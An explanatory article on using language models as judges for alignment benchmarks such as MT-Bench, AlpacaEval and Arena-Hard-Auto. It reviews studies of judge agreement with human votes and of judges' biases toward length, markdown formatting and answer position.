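# Language models as judges of alignment benchmarks, and their preference for style over substance

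## How does a language model score a benchmark answer?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. Traditionally, the rule is an answer key. Many benchmarks presented as measures of alignment (roughly, how well a model's behaviour fits what people want from it) have no key. Their designers instead prompt a second language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, to score, label or compare the answers. Since 2023, experiments have found that LLM judges favour answers for their length, formatting and tone, sometimes more than for their factual accuracy or safety. How much this distorts a benchmark's results depends on how the benchmark converts the judge's verdicts into a score.

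Researchers usually frame the problem as style against substance. Style is how an answer is presented, including its length, formatting, tone and wording. Substance is what the answer says or does, that is, whether it is accurate, safe and follows the instruction. The two can overlap, since a numbered list can make a recipe easier to cook from, but most of the experiments change one while trying to keep the other constant.

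### Post-training and alignment

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. The resulting model can continue a passage but won't reliably answer a request. Post-training covers every later change to the model's parameters. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes its aim as turning the model into a useful assistant. It typically has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model instructions paired with good answers and train it to produce similar answers. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of answers to the same instruction. Each pair has a preference label, which records which answer a person or a model preferred, and developers train the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones.

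The second stage largely explains why judged benchmarks caught on. When models are trained on people's preferences between answers, the obvious test of a new method is whether people prefer the new model's answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers published many preference-optimisation methods and needed a cheap way to run that test.

Preference is not the same as alignment, though. Under a common definition, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021, an aligned assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. Feuer and colleagues measure these qualities through proxies with known answers: instruction following for helpfulness, world knowledge for honesty, and performance on safety tests for harmlessness. The honesty proxy is the loosest. A model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it, as they point out, but a model that knows the truth can still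 say something else. There is also little agreement on the underlying concepts. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and singled out alignment as a category that often targets contested ideas, such as harmlessness.

### Why an answer key is not enough

A few lines of code can mark a multiple-choice test, but open-ended answers are harder to score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, an early judged benchmark. One of its questions asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program can check the first letter of each sentence, but not whether the post is engaging.

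Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE avoid this problem by counting the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. That works tolerably for translation, where good answers resemble one another, but badly for blog posts, where two excellent answers might have hardly a phrase in common. Newer metrics compare meaning, but they still need references, and nobody can collect enough to cover the range of valid answers, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

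Tests with answer keys can also fail to measure what post-training changes. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a model without post-training, with Vicuna-13B, a version they had fine-tuned on conversations. When asked to give three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA repeated three times that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. Users strongly prefer models like Vicuna, but standard knowledge tests could not effectively distinguish them from models like LLaMA.

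People can tell them apart. On Chatbot Arena, a public site that the same group launched, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. But collecting votes is far too slow for a developer who wants to check a new version of a model every few days. An LLM judge gives a verdict in seconds, and in 2023 the verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human votes about as often as people's votes matched each other.

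### Comparing, scoring and labelling

Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to use a judge. In one, pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, needed 173,250 comparisons from each judge to match every pair of 22 models on 750 questions. Most benchmarks therefore compare every model with one fixed baseline model, which in this case reduces the number of comparisons to 16,500. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's.

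In single-answer grading, the judge marks one answer, say from 1 to 10, without comparing it to another. This is cheaper than comparing answers, but the marks can hide small differences between models, and they tend to change more than comparison results do when the benchmark's operator changes the judge.

In reference-guided grading, the judge also sees a correct solution. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 two models' answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. A reference solution makes judging much closer to marking with an answer key, but the method only works for questions where somebody can write one.

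Most safety benchmarks instead send a model requests that it should refuse or handle with care, and a safety judge labels each reply harmful or harmless. The judge may be a general chat model with suitable instructions or a smaller model trained only for this task. The score is the share of replies with a given label, so it doesn't require a baseline.

Research on judge bias often uses three benchmarks. One is MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that range from roleplay to coding. It uses single-answer grading, and a model's score is the average of the judge's marks out of 10.

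AlpacaEval is a pairwise benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a set of baseline answers. The instructions were chosen to resemble what users typed into a demonstration chatbot. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo generated the baseline answers and was also the judge. For each instruction, the judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model exactly level with the baseline scores 50%.

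The third benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, is also pairwise, and it is worth taking apart in detail because Feuer and colleagues ran their experiments on it.

### Arena-Hard-Auto, step by step

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics whose average was below five. They picked 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500 prompts. The resulting set leans heavily towards technical problem-solving,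 while the topic "flirty texting strategies", for example, scored low.

Each model under test answers all 500 prompts. The original baseline was GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and the default judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model from later that year. The judge receives each prompt with the model's answer and the baseline's answer, which are given the neutral names "assistant A" and "assistant B".

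The judge prompt requires the judge to write its own answer to the question first, then compare answers A and B with it and correct any mistakes it finds. Next, the judge considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, then whether they are creative and novel where the question calls for it, and finally whether they leave out important information. It ends with one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. A significant loss lowers a model's score more than a slight one.

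This prompt explicitly requires concision, defined as "clear and not verbose or excessive", so a judge that rewards length is going against its instructions. The prompt does not mention harm or safety, or specify how much a factual error should count relative to, for example, a missing detail.

The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. Zheng and colleagues had found that when GPT-4 judged two similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. When its verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. Judging 500 prompts twice takes 1,000 judgments per model, which cost about $20 in 2024.

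### From verdicts to a score

To turn wins and losses into one number per model, Arena-Hard-Auto uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their strengths. If the gap is zero, each wins half the time. If it is 0.5, the stronger model has a chance of $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%. Fitting means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Leaderboards often convert these strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. *JudgeArena* (2026), a shared framework for running judged benchmarks, multiplies each strength by 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, so a gap of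 0.5 becomes about 87 Elo points.

The formula can also predict results for pairs that no judge has compared. Suppose model A beats the baseline 62% of the time and model B beats it 38% of the time. Their strengths are then about 0.5 above and 0.5 below the baseline, a gap of about 1, so the formula predicts that A would beat B about 73% of the time. This only works if preferences are reasonably consistent from one opponent to the next, and earlier studies cited by Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that LLM judges break this assumption. When every comparison involves the same baseline, the fitted strength is essentially the win rate on a different scale, and the models rank in the same order.

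The Bradley–Terry model does not account for why an answer wins. If the judge prefers one answer because it gets a date right and another because it has nicer headings, the model treats both verdicts as identical wins. Feuer and colleagues call such preferences undifferentiated. They argue that authors who report only these scores implicitly assume that enough undifferentiated preferences will add up to better instruction following, less harm and sounder reasoning.

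Li and colleagues' last step is to estimate an error margin with the bootstrap. A program samples the existing judgments with replacement, so some judgments appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the scores. It repeats this 100 times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results, and it can reach about 4 percentage points for models near the 50% mark.

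That interval reflects chance variation in which judgments were sampled. It treats the judge, the judge prompt and the baseline as fixed, and Feuer and colleagues doubted that it captured the real uncertainty. Using GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, as judge, they varied the design choices of Arena-Hard-Auto to see which affected the results. Changing the baseline or the judge's instructions had the largest effect. Two of the more expensive precautions, having the judge write its own answer and running a second round with the positions swapped, made very little difference.

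Feuer and colleagues also replaced the carefully filtered prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models barely changed. They took this to suggest that judged scores depend only modestly on subject matter. The result is suggestive, but the test can't rule out that the better models were simply better at both history and code.

### How a judged benchmark differs from an answer key

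Feuer and colleagues list four structural differences between judged benchmarks and the older kind.

The most obvious drawback is that the judge is opaque. Anyone can read a script that compares an answer with a key, and the script gives the same mark every time. A judge usually explains its verdict, which Zheng and colleagues count as an advantage of the method, but the explanation is also model output and may not reflect what produced the verdict. Results also depend on which judge is used. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of recent judges, swapping one judge for another reversed the order of roughly a fifth to a quarter of the model pairs on Arena-Hard. Some of these reversals may come from answers cut off by a length cap, which judges may penalise differently.

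A judged score is also relative. A 60% win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto means that the judge preferred a model's answers to the baseline's about 60% of the time, though both answers may be wrong. The score therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 baselines on Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer version with 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. They compared the ranking that each baseline produced with the ranking from matching every pair of models directly. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) ranged from 0.96 for the best baseline to 0.82 for the worst, OpenAI's o3, which was the strongest model in the set. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts did little to show which of the others was better. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

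Judged benchmarks ask few questions over many subjects because each question is expensive to judge. Arena-Hard-Auto has two prompts for each of its 250 topics, whereas MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has about 12,000 questions. With so few prompts, it is hard to tell similar models apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that confirming a modest edge between two models (one wins 55% of the prompts on which their results differ) would take nearly 1,400 prompts with o3 as the baseline, almost twice as many as Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 contains. Feuer and colleagues argue that for one score to hold up across so many subjects, the judge would have to apply the same criteria to all of them, and the criteria that apply equally well to tax law and game programming tend to be stylistic.

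Finally, a judge needs instructions that set out the criteria and how to weigh them, whereas an answer key needs only a metric, such as the percentage correct. Where the instructions are missing or vague, the judge falls back on preferences it acquired in training. Feuer and colleagues call the written part explicit bias and the rest implicit bias, and they want benchmarks to make as much of the bias explicit as possible. They expect the other three problems to ease as models become cheaper to run, but they consider this one foundational, because no judge can choose between two answers without some way of ranking what matters. That seems right, although answer keys also involve value judgments, since somebody chose the questions, and Feuer and colleagues concede that reference answers can fall short of the truth on open-ended tasks such as summarisation. But the maker of a key settles those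 choices once, in public, while a judge may settle them again with every verdict. In Feuer and colleagues' experiments, the judges' overall preferences tracked style almost perfectly.

### How much rests on judged scores

Feuer and colleagues reviewed the main papers behind 19 academic post-training methods and found that 8 reported only scores from language model judges, including 7 of the 10 methods dated 2024. These proportions are rough, because they had chosen the methods for their own study and did not count experiments in appendices. Several of the papers that reported only judged scores claimed in their abstracts to improve instruction following, reduce harm or make answers more accurate.

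LLM judges are much more common in some areas of research than in others. Among the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all published by the end of 2024, 81% used exact matching against a key, 17% used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring, and 3% used only an LLM judge. The judges have become more common in research on open-ended text. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four language-technology conferences, and checked a sample by hand. They kept 3,334 papers on generating text. Fewer than 1% a year used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people. The study left out tasks with checkable answers, such as running code, so the 46% describes the part of the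 field where judges are most useful.

Publications from 2026 suggest that researchers still commonly use LLM judges. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a new preference-optimisation method, uses both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto, and JudgeArena supports AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of Arena-Hard's judge, many of the major open evaluation pipelines now use LLM judges. Companies also use them to check that a new version of a model has not got worse, to benchmark capabilities and to audit safety.

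## How well do judges agree with people?

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, in which six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the benchmark's questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each compared pairs of answers to at least 20 questions, casting about 3,000 votes in total. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and its preference counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

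When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they picked the same one 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. On a sample of 3,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time. When a participant in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Participants called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

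Zheng and colleagues paid participants $20 to judge 20 questions. GPT-4's judgments predicted a participant's about as well as another participant's did and cost far less, which is a good argument for LLM judges.

The headline figures are somewhat high because they leave out every comparison in which either judge declared a tie or GPT-4 contradicted itself. These made up over a third of all comparisons. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on the first question of each conversation, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random guessing would give about 33%.

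Agreement between people is also a lower standard than it sounds, because a judge can exceed it just by siding with the majority. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individual people 90% of the time when ties are excluded and 81% when they are included. GPT-4 was close to the first limit and well short of the second.

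Finally, some of the pairs were easy to judge. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was far stronger than the other, but about 70% of the time when the two were close. When developers compare two versions of the same model, the two are usually close.

### Correcting for chance

Percentages like these are hard to compare, because two raters will agree more often by luck when there are fewer verdicts to choose from. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

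$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree. The chance term, $p_e$, is how often they would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates but ignored the answers. If both raters choose the first answer half the time and the second answer half the time, $p_e$ is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

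In the 2023 results, GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, and its 66% agreement with ties corresponds to about 0.49. Both figures compare the same judge with the same people, so a reported agreement rate means little without knowing how ties were handled.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) repeated the comparison with 21 judges on MT-Bench's human votes. Agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They say the gap measures how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement rate leaves out. On a balanced choice between two answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

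More surprisingly, the best judges of early 2026 scored about the same as GPT-4 had in 2023. Judges had kept improving, since the newest ones were far ahead of older ones on tests with answer keys. But people probably disagree too much about MT-Bench answers for any judge to score much higher.

### A judge that only counts words

A judge that always picks the longer answer, regardless of content, would agree with people 65% of the time if people prefer the longer answer in 65% of pairs. If the order of the answers is random, the longer one comes first in about half the pairs, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is $(0.65 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.30$. On some published scales, that would count as "fair" agreement.

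AlpacaEval collected four human votes on each of about 650 pairs of answers and measured how often different judges matched the majority. The benchmark's GPT-4 judge matched it 69.2% of the time, while a single human vote matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time, more often than ChatGPT did as a judge (57.3%).

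The word counter does well because the people in the study liked long answers. When one answer was noticeably longer, they chose it 64% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time. Some of those longer answers were no doubt better, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge recognises good answers or shares people's bias towards long ones. A shared bias raises agreement, so a judge that corrects for it may look worse.

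According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's designers at first did not control for length and style because people in their data showed biases similar to the judge's. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could exploit those biases more than human preferences probably would have allowed. A judge may agree with people on ordinary answers and still be much easier to fool than they are with answers designed to win.

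### From single answers to rankings

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that the purpose of a benchmark is to rank models, and a judge can be wrong about many individual answers but still get the ranking right. This can happen when its mistakes are random, because they hurt every model about equally and average out over hundreds of questions. But a judge that consistently favours one kind of answer inflates the scores of the models that produce it.

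In AlpacaEval, the word counter agreed with people on more individual answers than ChatGPT did, but its ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.72 for ChatGPT and 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only nine models, but they suggest that people's votes reflected much more than length. Statistically controlling for length later raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

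A recent test of the same idea found less support for it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models. They preregistered the prediction that the judges would disagree with voters on single answers but rank the models similarly. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of the 36 model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

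| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Only the first half of the prediction held. The median tau was 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8 that Han and Kim had set. The kappas understate agreement because the sample contained only votes for one side or the other, so every tie that a judge declared counted as a disagreement. These ties don't explain the differences in ranking. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, rated Anthropic's models much more highly than voters did, and such a preference does not average out.

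The two best judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, did well. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models between which voters had a clear preference, and measured how many verdicts it took to recover that preference reliably. For these two judges, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the pairs, while 25 human votes were enough on only 15. So when a judge leans the same way as people, its verdicts can be less noisy than theirs. Luna, however, failed to recover the preference on 16 pairs at any sample size tested. A developer without human votes can't easily tell which kind of judge they have. Nor can they rely on the judge's size, since the two cheapest judges from Anthropic and Google beat Anthropic's larger ones.

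### Tasks on which agreement is poor

Agreement also depends heavily on the task. *Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on social conversations among several participants, where a good reply has to suit the speaker's persona and come at the right moment. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, and their kappa with people was only 0.11 to 0.17. In controlled tests, the judges, which the paper describes as "style classifiers", noticed when a reply wandered far off topic but otherwise preferred replies that sounded like a chatbot assistant to replies that sounded like natural conversation. These results suggest that the low agreement is not simply due to people disagreeing with each other about such conversations.

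Other results on subjective tasks are similar. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 rated everyday dialogue for intentionality and style. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.34 and 0.35, even after extensive work on the prompt. With only 50 samples, the true correlations could be much higher or lower. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that rank correlations between judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often changed how the models ranked.

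Judges do much better when the question is narrow. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts wrote a rubric for each task, and judges and experts then marked whether each answer met each criterion. On 101 tasks, the two best judges had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, while two experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. This doesn't contradict the poor results on dialogue, because checking an answer against a criterion is a different task from choosing the better of two answers. A finding that judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other applies only to the task tested, so a benchmark's designers can't assume it holds for their task because it held for MT-Bench.

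### What people's votes reward

All these comparisons treat human votes as the standard, but people also respond to presentation. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in model outputs, such as factual mistakes, repetition and needless refusals. A separate group rated the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request had much smaller effects. Harmful outputs were too rare for the experiment to show how much people would penalise them.

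In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to tell the models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they actually contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

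Assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68. That correlation alone proves little, since confidence may be appropriate in a good answer, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with checked errors is stronger evidence because it shows that people misjudged something that has a right answer. A judge that matched these crowdworkers' ratings perfectly would make the same mistakes.

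Single votes are noisy as well. In Han and Kim's data, all three of the cheaper judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner. If their disagreements were independent, that would happen only 3.5% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have chosen an answer that most people would consider worse, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which. Han and Kim also cite an analysis of 1,460 comparisons from 2026 by the Arena team, who run the voting site. Even when all twelve judges there chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

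### Whose preferences?

Averaging many votes removes much of this noise, but it may also hide real differences between people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena. The personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 using Elo ratings updated after each vote.

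Gârbacea and colleagues don't have enough data per user to support their conclusion that a single leaderboard actively misleads most users. The average user asked roughly 59 questions, spread over 20 models, so each model appeared about six times in a typical user's votes. Personal rankings from so few votes would differ a lot even if everyone had identical tastes. Bradley–Terry ratings are especially unreliable here, because a model that has won its only two comparisons looks almost unbeatable, whereas each vote changes an Elo rating only a little. This could explain why the two methods produced such different correlations from the same votes.

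People's preferences probably do vary to some extent. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' Elo ratings from the topics and style of their questions with 35% less error than by assuming that everyone had average ratings, but they tested this on only 18 users. The votes date from 2023, so the size of the effect today is unknown. If people do differ in this way, a judge that matches the average vote will be wrong for many of them.

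### Is preference a legitimate target?

One reply to this is that human preference needs no further justification. Zheng and colleagues call it a direct measure of a chatbot's usefulness in open-ended conversation. People use chatbots for their own purposes, and someone who finds a structured, confident answer easier to act on is not making a mistake. On this view, a judge that favors answers with headings because users prefer them is working as intended, and researchers who dismiss this as bias are putting their own taste ahead of the users'.

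This argument holds for a benchmark that claims only to predict what users will choose, and it is a good reason not to treat every stylistic preference as an error. It is weaker when applied to accuracy. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers chose confident answers without noticing that they were wrong. Most users who want correct information would presumably not endorse that choice if they knew about the error.

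The reply is weakest for safety, because the person who likes an answer may not be the person it harms. Someone who wants help writing a threatening letter will prefer the model that writes it. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that the benchmark doesn't measure the harm a model could cause, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their study largely neglected safety. They expected that changing the judge prompt could extend the method to honesty and harmlessness, but the agreement rates that made LLM judges popular were for judgments of general helpfulness.

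## How much do length, formatting and tone change a verdict?

Controlled experiments can distinguish good judgement from a preference for long, tidy answers better than agreement rates can. The experimenter changes one surface feature of an answer while keeping its content the same, then asks the judge to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so that a bias towards the first answer isn't mistaken for a preference about style.

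Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges in this way and then tried nine methods of making their verdicts more reliable. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, so the judges are models of that period. Soumik's measure of bias is

$$b = P(\text{judge picks the version with the feature}) - P(\text{judge picks the version without it})$$

Ties count for neither side. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. If a judge never declares a tie, a score of 0.76 means it picked the version with the feature 88% of the time.

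| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter | Picked the complete answer over a truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

### Formatting

Markdown is the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik's set contained 50 answers, each in a markdown version and a plain-prose version, and four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown.

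To check whether markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two people are a very small panel, and they agreed with each other on barely half the pairs. Even so, the gap between their rate and those of the two Gemini models is too wide to be explained by sampling error.

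The preference also depended on the subject. Pro and Claude chose markdown every time on maths questions, but their scores on creative writing were only +0.25 and 0. Headings and lists suit a worked solution better than a story, so part of the preference on technical questions may be sound judgement. However, each of these figures comes from only ten questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges, also wrote both versions of every answer, so the results may partly reflect how that one model turns prose into markdown.

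### Position

Recent measurements conflict on whether the position bias that Zheng and colleagues found in GPT-4 has mostly disappeared. In Soumik's test, no judge's position score exceeded 0.04 when the two answers were identical. But Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins on MT-Bench departed from 50%, and found departures of 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points across 21 judges. The departure was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown almost no position bias in Soumik's test. Flash also gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated a prompt, so repetition alone would not have exposed the bias.

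This is probably because identical answers make a tie obvious, whereas position matters when two answers differ and neither is clearly better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, with no option to declare a tie. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article moved from the top of the prompt to the bottom, three of the four judges switched from favouring the first summary to favouring the second.

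Letting the judges declare ties didn't fix this, and the share of inconsistent verdicts went up in six of the eight combinations. Zarei and colleagues then asked about one criterion at a time. In that setup, allowing ties and having the judge write an analysis of the summaries first reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But this drop came largely from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders on more than half of the comparisons and picked a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%.

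Position bias probably affects rankings less than you would expect from these numbers, because a model can't control whether its answer comes first, whereas it can write long answers full of headings. A benchmark that judges every pair in both orders also cancels most of the position bias, leaving extra noise.

### When is a preference for length a bias?

Length can greatly affect benchmark scores. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by telling it to be wordy instead of brief. But longer answers are often more complete, so a judge may be right to prefer them.

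Soumik tried to separate the two explanations with two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a model had padded a short answer without adding new facts, typically from about 64 words to 178. In another 25, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was better. A judge that assessed only length would prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that assessed only substance would prefer it only in the second.

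Claude and GPT-4o fit the second description. Pro, Flash and Llama fall in between, since they favored padded answers but did not always choose them. The truncated pairs alone can't show that a judge is free of length bias, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get all of them right.

With 50 padded pairs, chance can move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's −0.12 is compatible with no preference. Soumik also first scored the pairs incorrectly, using their position instead of their actual length, although the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50. One of the published paper's summary claims is still that all five judges prefer concise answers, which the corrected figures contradict.

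Norman and colleagues, by contrast, describe length bias as small. In their data, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. All five of Soumik's judges were among their 21, so newer models can't explain the disagreement. It must come from the method. Norman and colleagues used answers as models had naturally written them. Some will be long because they are thorough and others because they ramble, and the two effects could cancel out, so a near-zero correlation on such answers doesn't rule out an effect of padding.

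Length also clearly mattered for summaries. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a winner, although winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite each summary until it met a fixed word budget. This cut the average gap to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. This test doesn't isolate length either, since a summary with 14 extra words can include another fact, and the rewriting may have changed the content.

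Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer a more principled way to draw the line. They assume that the quality $Q$ a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z|x) \propto D(z|x) + H(z|x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which doesn't depend on length and covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Repeating a paragraph makes an answer longer but adds no information mass.

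Researchers tested the effect of length on AlpacaEval. They used the benchmark's GPT-4 baseline as the model under test too, so an ordinary answer scores 50%. Length alone didn't raise the win rate. It fell below 50% when they pasted the same answer three times, and answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. But asking the model for comprehensive answers raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for brief ones lowered it to 16.0%.

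When people compared the same answers, the comprehensive ones had a win rate of 61.6% and the brief ones 10.8%. The brief answers did even worse with people than with GPT-4. GPT-4's preference for detail was therefore hardly a bias here if the aim is to predict what people choose.

To see how much of the advantage came from length, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length bands and compared each test answer with a baseline from the same band. The win rate of the comprehensive answers dropped from 65.8% to 55.4%, so about two-thirds of their lead over 50% had come from being compared with shorter answers.

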